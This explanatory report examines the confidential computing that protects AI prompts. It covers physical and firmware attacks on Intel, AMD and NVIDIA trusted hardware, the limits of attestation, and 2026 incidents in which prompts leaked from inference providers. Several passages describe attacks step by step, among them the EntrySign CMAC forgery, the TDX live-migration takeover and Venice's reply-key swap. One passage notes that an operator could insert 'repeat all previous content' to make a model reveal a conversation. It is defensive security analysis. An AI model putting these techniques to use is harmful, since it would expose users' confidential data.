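Intel and AMD say they do not promise protection against these attacks. Intel (2025) says it had disclosed these limits in its 2021 paper on server SGX. Intel did not assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. In its statement on the work of Chuang and colleagues, Intel takes the same position and lists the affected processors as its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6.

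AMD does not plan to fix Battering RAM (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) or TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). It did fix BadRAM, possibly because some versions of that attack need only software.

NVIDIA's 2025 white paper also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion doesn't apply well to the use of a borrowed GPU report, which requires no tampering with the GPU. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has since added anything to its GPU reports that would identify the server.

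De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which controls physical access to the servers. A technician or contractor could install an interposer in one brief visit, or someone could plant it while the server is in transit. A government could also compel access. Once the interposer is in place, the attack runs entirely in software.

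The chip makers disclosed these limits, including replay, in their technical papers. But the researchers are more convincing about how companies market these systems. The claim that "not even the cloud provider" can read a prompt is too strong if it holds only while the provider's staff do not tamper with the memory modules.

### Revocation and lists of accepted machines

Intel and AMD can revoke a chip's certificate, which makes clients that check for revocation reject the chip's attestation reports. But someone first has to discover and report that the key was stolen, and a careful thief might avoid detection by using it against only a few people.

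A list of accepted machines works even when nobody has noticed a theft. Intel's certificate ties each key to an identifier for one processor, so a key from the attacker's own server cannot pass as a key from a listed server. Apple's ledger of the Google machines it uses and Meta's log of approved chips both apply this idea. Every blockchain network that publicly responded to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted which machines could join or began to do so, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

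The list protects much less against the company whose machines are on it, because the identifier still matches if that company attacks one of its own listed servers.

### Can a client tell where a machine is?

A user who has no list of their own can rely on a signed statement from the machine's owner. In Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a cloud company signs a processor's identifier together with the owner's name, and the client compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes the format and open-source tools for it.

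An endorsement identifies a processor's owner but does not describe how well the owner guards it. It can also go out of date, since Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default and the format has no way to revoke a single one. A company that sells a server should reset the processor's identity so that old endorsements no longer match.

*TEE Anchor* offers a similar scheme for Intel, AMD and Arm that lets the owner withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. In tests, its check took about five milliseconds. The design by Rezabek and colleagues is slower. It relies on a Trusted Platform Module, which takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its report and is another component that may have flaws.

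The Ritual engineer's review found that AWS and Azure sign evidence that a machine is theirs, but Google did not do so for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. Anyone could therefore run Google's published VM firmware on their own TDX server and produce a report that looked as if it came from Google. Google does sign the evidence for Confidential Space, and it was reportedly working to link processor identifiers to its ordinary machines, but it is unclear whether that link is available yet.

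If an owner will not sign, outside witnesses can help. The Proof of Cloud Alliance sends people to confirm that a particular processor is under a given provider's control. Each processor needs a separate check, so this would be hard to apply to a large fleet.

### What guards and better encryption would stop

All of these statements depend on the data centre's physical security. The Ritual engineer lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. Attaching an interposer there would probably involve several people and leave traces, so the guards are a strong defence against outsiders and a fair one against a lone employee. But the guards work for the cloud company, so they don't protect a customer from the company itself.

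Changes to the memory encryption would also protect the customer from the company. The table compares these changes with the three main methods of attack.

| Defence | Watching repeated ciphertext (WireTap, TEE.fail) | Redirecting addresses (BadRAM, Battering RAM) | Dropping writes (DDRop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory check at start-up | No effect | Stops BadRAM only | No effect |
| TDX cryptographic integrity | No effect | Additional protection, according to Intel | Protects other VMs, but the attacker can still forge their own VM's measurement |
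| Integrity, freshness and new ciphertext at every write | Should stop it | Should stop it | Should stop it |

Cryptographic integrity is worth switching on where the cloud company offers it, but it leaves the encryption deterministic and does not reject old data. Early SGX had the combination in the last row, but Intel gave it up to protect larger memories. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption engine through a microcode update, so existing servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

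No server processor with the full combination appears to be on sale as of December 2026. Amir (2026) reported in November, in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon. The chip pictured is a Versal Gen 2, one of AMD's programmable chips, and it is unclear whether EPYC server processors will get the same feature. Even if they do, shielding the silicon alone would not protect the connections between the processor and its memory modules, where an interposer sits.

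## Which failures have exposed prompts in practice?

In the second half of 2026, attackers stole prompts from at least three companies that run AI models, and an intruder at NEAR AI could have read confidential requests inside a TEE. Where the cause is known, the weakness was in the serving software, its settings, the message format or ordinary systems outside the TEE. None of the cases described here involved breaking a chip's encryption or forging its attestation.

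### How Dragos planted secrets in prompts

The broadest evidence comes from the industrial security company Dragos. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that Dragos researchers put canary tokens, which are planted secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them, in about two million prompts. Between July and November, the team sent these prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and unique credentials, including AWS keys to empty accounts with full logging. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could link each use of a secret to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

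Anyone who uses one of the keys must have obtained the text of that prompt, because nobody could guess the key and Dragos had put it nowhere else. A leak from Dragos itself is possible but would hardly explain thefts concentrated at particular providers during short periods. A used key does not show where along the route the thief read it. An opened link is weaker evidence, because a security scanner can open links automatically without anyone reading the prompt.

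An unused key is weak evidence that a provider kept prompts private, because a thief looking for patients' records might never try an AWS key. The study can therefore show that a provider leaked prompts, but not that the others didn't.

Dragos also mapped the routes that requests took. Each prompt included a link to an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. When the team sent slightly faulty requests, each router added its own wrapping to the error message from the next system, which exposed the chain of systems. Several hundred of about 2,000 routes included a system that Dragos could not identify.

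### What the planted secrets revealed

Dragos found thefts at three hosting providers, the earliest from mid-July. None knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the providers were processing real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

In the largest breach, Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each in a single request. The attacker stole every request from those periods and tested some keys within hours. The attacker even obtained keys from requests that no model ever processed, because the provider had refused them. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived at the provider's front end. KBY Technologies rightly treats this as an interpretation, not a confirmed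 cause.

If Dragos is right, encryption from the customer's device into a TEE should have prevented this theft, because the front end would have held only ciphertext. A zero-data-retention (ZDR) setting could not have prevented it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a marketplace where sellers offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected customers' prompts. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. A routing service had also been sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers.

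A Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection". Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy.

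MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, later described a similar practice. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, MiniMax announced on 24 November that its security monitoring had logged links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. Some of those requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. MiniMax says it has turned this off on the routes it confirmed and deleted the logged links. Apart from the opened links, it found no disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked.

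It is unclear whether MiniMax is the lab in the Dragos study. Dragos concluded that the person who posted the link had read a stored copy of the whole prompt, but a log containing only links would also explain the post. A TEE would not automatically prevent this kind of leak.

### What OpenRouter did

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew zero-data-retention (ZDR) eligibility from 125 endpoints, each one provider's service for a particular model. Researchers had flagged some of the providers behind these endpoints, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

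OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually. It is also checking whether providers forward requests to third parties, and it requires validation before it restores an endpoint's eligibility. This is a clear improvement on accepting a provider's word, but a dishonest provider could learn to recognise the test prompts and handle them differently.

OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). KBY Technologies points out that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three providers OpenRouter removed are the three where Dragos found thefts. Miller writes that OpenRouter "apparently" removed AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and takes the names from a post on X by Jordan Nanos, a writer at the research company SemiAnalysis.

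The evidence is strongest for Phala. OpenRouter links to Phala's incident report, and Miller found that OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November and none afterwards. Miller also notes that providers using TEEs handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so they are overrepresented among the removals. But only one of the three removed providers used TEEs, and that sample is far too small to show that TEE providers are less secure than others.

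Ordinary providers had failures too. OpenRouter links to a notice from Together about leaked prompts from June and July 2026. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) list a breach at Fireworks that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

### An intruder inside NEAR AI's TEE

At NEAR AI, the intruder reached the place where prompts have to be readable. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) blames a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models, which let an outsider run code on one inference server. Miller's account adds two mistakes by NEAR AI itself:

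1. SGLang has control routes, web addresses through which an administrator can manage the server. One of them updates the model's weights, and it could turn the data it received into running code.
2. These routes are meant to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one.
3. A proxy that NEAR AI had written stood between the routes and the outside world. A bug in it let an outside request through.
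4. The attacker used that request to run malicious code inside the TEE.

A user's encryption could not protect requests at this point, because the proxy decrypts each one before passing it to SGLang. NEAR AI says the intruder could have observed requests on the server on 8 November, including confidential ones, but it does not say that the intruder did. Miller dates the intrusion to between 6 and 8 November.

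The intruder moved from the server to other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product. They also took the settings, logs and chat histories of 18 AI agents running on an older system outside the TEE's hardware protection. Those chat histories are the only conversations that NEAR AI has confirmed as stolen.

NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its inference servers and replaced its credentials. It says it will now examine the inference software and surrounding services as rigorously as the enclave.

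According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), NEAR AI has not said which versions of SGLang are vulnerable, whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day, or whether the server handled any chats from Leo, the browser company Brave's assistant. Brave uses NEAR AI's TEEs to run the model GLM 5.3 Flash for Leo. The configuration file that Miller cites for the missing password is for the same model, but this does not establish which server the intruder reached.

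Checking the attestation during the attack would probably have revealed nothing, because the intruder took over the machine after it had started. A careful customer could have noticed the problem only beforehand, by reading the public configuration and seeing that the server's control routes had no password, and could then have refused to use the server.

### Phala's two incidents

Phala's November breach had a different cause. Miller, citing the company's incident report, says the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode and that the attacker also got into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

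Miller treats this as one of the breaches that Dragos uncovered. It is unclear exactly which checks the bypass mode turned off or how many customers' prompts the attacker read.

If that mode changed the measured software or settings, a client that accepted only the production values would have refused to connect. If the bypass was in a component that the measurement did not cover, the client would have seen nothing wrong. Many of Phala's users could not check anyway, because most of its traffic came through OpenRouter and they relied on the gateway to check for them.

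An unrelated flaw in June affected customers who rented confidential VMs from Phala to run their own software. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that parts of the company's management interface did not check whether users owned the VMs they were changing. An attacker replaced the start-up script on about 100 VMs with one that sent their secrets to an outside server. Saving the change restarted each VM, which then ran the script with full privileges and access to the decrypted secrets.

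The attack lasted about a day, until a customer noticed something odd. Phala says the hardware and attestation chain were not affected. The flaw exposed passwords and keys, but Phala does not report any stolen prompts. A stolen database password could still give an attacker access to the records a customer's application uses. If the measurement covered the new script, a client that compared measurements after the restart could have detected the change.

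### How someone could read Venice's encrypted answers

A researcher who writes under the name KTibow reported that Venice's encrypted mode, which relies on other companies' TEEs, does not protect the key used to encrypt the answer. There is no known theft from this weakness.

Suppose the doctor asks a question through this service. The doctor's device encrypts the question to the TEE's public key and includes its own public key for the reply. According to Miller, the reply key travels outside the encryption, in a plain header that Venice's server rewrites on every request. A dishonest employee, or an intruder on that server, could exploit this as follows:

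1. The attacker replaces the doctor's public key with their own and forwards the encrypted question.
2. The TEE decrypts the question, runs the model and encrypts the answer to the attacker's key.
3. The attacker reads the answer, encrypts it again with the doctor's key and sends it on.

The doctor would receive a normal answer, and the attestation would be valid because the TEE had run its program as written. The attacker would learn only the answer this way, but answers often repeat much of the question. KTibow also claims that Venice or Phala could insert the instruction "repeat all previous content", which would make the model reveal the rest of the conversation.

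The format originated at NEAR AI, and Phala has kept it to support older clients. A client cannot tell from the attestation whether Venice has replaced the reply key, but someone reading the message format could have spotted the risk. One remedy would be to put the key inside the encrypted request, where Venice could not replace it unnoticed. It is unclear whether Venice has responded to the report or changed the format. Unless the format has changed, a customer should assume that Venice's server could obtain the answers.

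| Case | What failed | Hardware or attestation at fault? | What a careful client could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest theft found by Dragos | Probably the provider's front end | No sign of it | Only the later use of a planted secret |
| NEAR AI, November | SGLang, a missing password and a proxy bug | No | The missing password, before the attack |
| Phala, November | Bypass mode and an outside dashboard | No sign of a hardware flaw; the server bypassed protections | The bypass mode, if the measurement covered it |
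| Phala, June | An ownership check outside the TEE | No, according to Phala | The changed script, if the measurement covered it |
| Venice | An unprotected reply key in the message format | No | The risk, by studying the format |

### Why public code and volunteer reviews missed the flaws

NEAR AI's reviewers came close to preventing the attack. In August, an audit by the app maker teemoon recorded that SGLang's control routes had no password. In September, teemoon added that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and outside requests. By teemoon's own account, its audits missed both flaws that the attack used, a bug in the proxy and a control route that could run code.

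Each finding probably seemed tolerable by itself, because either a proxy that blocked every outside request or a password on the routes behind it would have reduced the risk. To see the danger, a reviewer had to follow one request through NEAR AI's proxy, its configuration and SGLang's own code, which is a lot to expect from someone who was also checking dozens of software images.

The usual review method is also better suited to finding tampering by the host than to finding flaws in software that the hardware has reported accurately. Miller describes it as collecting the attestation evidence and looking for a place where the host could change what runs, or what that software can reach, without the attestation showing it. This can reveal, for example, a login key that the operator has secretly added.

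Volunteers had reviewed Venice's code four times since March without noticing the reply-key problem. Miller wrote one of the reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who built a local program to encrypt requests to Venice, wrote two. KTibow found the problem while tracing which companies run the models that other services resell. Reviews that take the same approach can miss the same problem, so a provider would gain more from reviewers who ask different questions than from repeating the same checks.

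Before the attacks, according to Miller, the developer Steve Phillips had reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software in a development bypass mode. It is unclear how Phala handled that report, or whether NEAR AI knew about teemoon's findings. NEAR AI didn't need proof that its missing password was exploitable to set one, and doing so would probably have stopped the attack on it even though nobody had found the other two flaws.

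Professional reviewers have more time and access, and those who audited WhatsApp's system found serious problems before its launch. But an audit examines one version, and NEAR AI changed its software many times between July and November. Public code at least allowed outsiders to work out what had gone wrong. NEAR AI's incident report mentions neither the missing password nor the proxy bug, but Miller could trace the password problem to the company's published configuration files.

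## How much must users trust the chip makers?

Users have to trust the chip makers almost completely, because the makers design the hardware, install its keys and sign its firmware. A maker normally cannot read a prompt by itself, since it doesn't run the server or carry the traffic. But if the maker helped the operator, or someone stole its signing keys, every check on the doctor's device could succeed while the prompt went to an unprotected machine. No such case appears to be publicly known. The documented failures are mistakes, including one that let a server's administrator load forged instructions into AMD's processors.

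### What the makers control

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each control several things on which attestation depends:

| What the maker controls | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Build in a hidden way to read protected memory |
| Keys installed at the factory | Keep copies and sign false reports |
| Signing certificates | Certify a key that is not inside any protected chip |
| Firmware updates | Sign a version that leaks data and give it to one operator |
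| Reference measurements | List altered firmware as approved |
| Revocation | Leave a stolen key valid |
| Online verification service, where the client uses one | Report that false evidence is genuine |

Chip makers also decide how long to support a technology. In October 2026, Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. An SGX enclave currently signs TDX reports, so later processors will need another way to sign them, and it is unclear what Intel will use.

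### How a maker could defeat attestation

Suppose a government orders a chip maker to help it read the doctor's prompts. The maker creates a key on an ordinary computer and falsely certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The government can then forge a report, just as a thief with an extracted key can, and the doctor's device encrypts the prompt so that the government's computer can decrypt it. A dishonest employee with access to the certificate system, or an intruder who broke into it, could carry out the same attack.

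The attacker also has to divert the doctor's connection. A list of accepted machines would make the attack harder, although the maker could put a listed machine's identifier in the false certificate. The maker could instead sign firmware that copies protected memory, but the server's operator would have to install it.

According to ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the technology does not protect against the chip manufacturer, its suppliers, or anyone powerful enough to coerce them.

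The likelihood of such coercion is disputed. Techzine argues that a US surveillance law, RISAA, requires companies such as Intel and AMD to give intelligence agencies access, even to systems in Europe run by a European company. That is a journalist's reading of the law. There appears to be no public record of such an order to a chip maker, but this is weak reassurance because the order would probably be secret.

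### The flaw in AMD's microcode signatures

AMD can patch a processor's microcode (its internal instructions), and the processor is supposed to accept only patches that AMD has signed. Researchers at Google found a way around this check and named the vulnerability EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161).

Each patch comes with AMD's public key and a signature. The processor hashes the key to confirm that it is AMD's, then hashes the patch to check the signature. Both steps need a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. AMD instead used CMAC, a method that two parties with a shared secret key use to detect changes to a message. CMAC processes the input in 16-byte blocks:

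Sᵢ = E(Sᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ)

Mᵢ is the current block, Sᵢ is the running result, and E is AES encryption under the secret key. A slightly different last step produces the output. Anyone who knows the key can calculate every running result, so they can change the early blocks of a patch and choose the next block to cancel the difference.

As a simplified example with four-bit blocks, suppose the genuine patch has a running result of 0110 and its next block is 0011. Their XOR, 0101, is then encrypted. An attacker's altered patch has a running result of 1100, so the attacker sets the next block to 1001, which also gives an XOR of 0101. If the remaining blocks stay the same, so does the final output. The attacker needs only a place in the patch where one meaningless block does no harm.

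The key therefore had to stay secret, yet every processor had to contain it. Google explains that extracting the key from a single chip would endanger every other chip with the same key (quoted in Solar Designer, 2025, *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*). The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a US government standard. AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. The researchers used the key to create new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and a patch that matched a genuine signature.

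*EntrySign* (Nspace and spq, 2025), a talk by two of the people who found the flaw, describes how to run arbitrary microcode on AMD processors from Zen to Zen 5 and change how instructions behave. An operator could, for example, make the instruction that supplies random numbers return predictable values, then guess the keys that a confidential VM creates. AMD confirmed that the flaw could compromise both the confidentiality and the integrity of a VM under SEV-SNP. The attacker needs administrator rights on the server. That would limit the danger on an ordinary computer, but confidential computing is meant to keep out administrators too.

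### How the fix reaches the customer

Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent a fix to its customers on 17 December. The flaw nearly became public in January 2025, when the computer maker ASUS mentioned the patch on a download page and then deleted the reference. Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February, but AMD did not add Zen 5 to its list of affected processors until April.

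The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates the Secure Processor so the new check is in place before the main processor cores can try to load a forged patch. A confidential VM can confirm the fix from its attestation report. AMD's bulletin gives the minimum SEV-SNP firmware value as hexadecimal 18 (decimal 24) on third-generation EPYC processors and hexadecimal 17 (decimal 23) on most fourth-generation ones.

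The client has to reject any patch level below the fixed one, because a server with old firmware can still produce a validly signed report. The security company Binarly (2025) warns that an attacker could use a documented method to roll back microcode and return a patched machine to its vulnerable state.

Version numbers do not always show a fix, however. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a possible way for someone with physical access to run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD considers the attack outside its threat model but released a fix. On third-generation EPYC processors, the fix did not change the boot-loader version, so a client that compared only version numbers could miss it. AMD identifies the fix by a separate flag in the platform information.

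### What the reviews of Intel TDX found

Intel has let outside engineers examine TDX at least three times:

| Reviewers | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google with Intel, published in 2023 | Source code of version 1.0 before release | 10 vulnerabilities |
| Microsoft with Intel | Version 1.5 | Six vulnerabilities |
| Google with Intel, published in February 2026 | Version 1.5, mainly moving running VMs between servers and dividing a VM into smaller ones | Five vulnerabilities and 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions |

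Google Project Zero (2023), a team that looks for security flaws, worked with Google Cloud on the earliest review of Intel TDX. The review took nine months and considered 81 possible lines of attack, according to SoS-VO's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*. It found ten flaws. Intel fixed nine in the code and addressed the tenth by changing its written guidance. Popular Science reported that Intel did this before the processors entered production. The joint report by Microsoft and Intel covers the later version of TDX, which Google then examined for five months in 2025.

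The most serious flaw in Google's latest review let a malicious host take over a VM completely. As *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* explains, the attack abused the procedure for moving a VM to another server:

1. The host begins to import the VM's settings and sends a flood of interrupts, so that the import pauses partway through.
2. The host calls a function meant for creating new VMs. It asks for debug mode and deliberately includes another setting that is invalid.
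3. The function switches on debug mode, then notices the invalid setting and stops without undoing the change.
4. The host resumes the import. Because the VM is now in debug mode, the host can read the key that protects the transferred data.

The host could start a move on one machine, never finish it, and keep reading the running VM's memory, so it did not need a second server. The attack worked only on VMs configured to allow such moves, and a customer can see that setting in the attestation report. The other four flaws could leak memory from the TDX Module.

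Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities in updates released between September and December 2025, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities against its customers. But Intel planned to wait until after the announcement on 10 February 2026 to begin the process that lets clients verify whether a machine has the updates. The chip maker therefore decides both when a fix arrives and when a machine without it stops counting as up to date.

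The reviews are good evidence that Intel accepts outside scrutiny, but they cover only part of what users must trust. Google could not examine MCHECK, a program that checks the processor's configuration, because Intel did not provide its source code. Side channels and the enclave that signs TDX reports were also out of scope. Two earlier reviews had already examined TDX when the latest one found a flaw that allowed a complete takeover, so other serious flaws probably remain.

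### Making the hardware easier to check

Publishing firmware lets people look for flaws without the maker's permission. The TDX code that Google reviewed was already public (Valamehr, 2026, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*). Anyone could have looked for the debug-mode flaw, but finding it took a team with months to work on it, Intel's help and AI tools. Outsiders also need a reproducible build to confirm that the public code matches the program Intel signs.

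Independent certification would add a more systematic test. ANSSI reported in October 2025 that none of the platforms from Intel, AMD and Arm had been evaluated under Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. The scheme did not yet have a profile for this kind of remote execution.

Chip makers can also publish the design of the root of trust, the part of a chip that checks everything else. Caliptra, a project that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, publishes the circuit design and firmware of such a component. This lets outsiders find mistakes like the misuse of CMAC before the chip goes into production. Publishing the design does not prove that a finished chip matches it, and the maker may still install the keys and issue the certificates.

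### Two makers can help or hurt

Requiring two unrelated makers to vouch for the same software protects against a compromise of either one. Suppose, for illustration, that each maker has a 2% chance of losing control of its signing keys in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance that an attacker gets both sets of keys is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Apple applies this principle to its servers at Google by requiring evidence from at least two independent vendors.

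The risk of exposure rises when two chips both have to keep a secret. In a typical service, the processor and the GPU each handle the prompt in readable form. If each had an independent 2% chance of a flaw that exposed it, the chance of exposure would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or 3.96%. NVIDIA's signature does not reduce the danger from a flaw in Intel's processor, because each company vouches only for its own chip. The same is true of Google's confidential TPUs, which depend on AMD host processors, according to TechRadar.

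Signatures from two chip makers for the same software make it harder to lie about what is running, but they don't fix a processor that leaks its memory. The risks may not be independent either, since the two makers can use the same factory or answer to the same government.

### One maker or many operators

According to Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the operator loses access to the data if the hardware works properly, but the user has to trust the hardware supplier instead. For most users this is a good exchange. An operator controls the server every day, so its administrators and contractors, or anyone who breaks in, may get a chance to read prompts. A chip maker ordinarily has no access to the server once it has sold the chip. Researchers can also buy a processor and attack it in their own laboratory, which they can't do with a cloud company's internal systems.

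The objection to relying on chip makers is that it concentrates risk. A dishonest operator endangers its own customers, whereas AMD's reused key affected several generations of processors in data centres around the world. The concentration is also geographical. *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* (Sardar, 2026) points out that Europe depends on chip makers outside Europe and that someone could attack the supply chain. SC Media lists Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, among those questioning whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty.

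These are strong reasons not to rely on confidential computing for protection from a chip maker or its government. But they give customers little reason to turn it off, because an ordinary cloud server usually contains the same companies' chips and also lets the operator read the data. ANSSI recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence. For highly sensitive data, it advises customers to consider whether they can trust the whole supply chain.

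### Cryptographic alternatives

Two other methods protect a prompt with mathematics, so the user does not have to trust the server's chip to keep it secret. With homomorphic encryption, the doctor's device encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. The server computes directly on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted answer that only the device can decrypt.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, is far too slow for an ordinary chat service. Forough and colleagues give an overhead of 100 to 10,000 times, so ten seconds of work would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. At the worst throughput loss in the B200 tests, 39%, the same work would take about 16 seconds. Homomorphic encryption also does not by itself prove that the server used the promised model.

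Multiparty computation splits the data among several servers, none of which can read it alone. Suppose the device needs to send the number 7. It sends 52 to one server and 56 to another. These add up to 108, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. To multiply by a weight of 3, each server triples its share and takes the remainder after dividing by 101, giving 55 and 67. These add up to 122, which leaves a remainder of 21, the correct answer.

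That multiplication is fast because both servers know the weight. If the weights are secret too, or the model needs to do more than add and multiply by known numbers, the servers have to exchange messages. A language model has many such operations in every layer and repeats them for every token, so the delays add up quickly.

The servers must also belong to organisations that will not combine their shares. If both servers ran on processors from the same maker, a hidden flaw in those processors could expose both shares, so a user worried about chip makers would need servers with chips from different companies.
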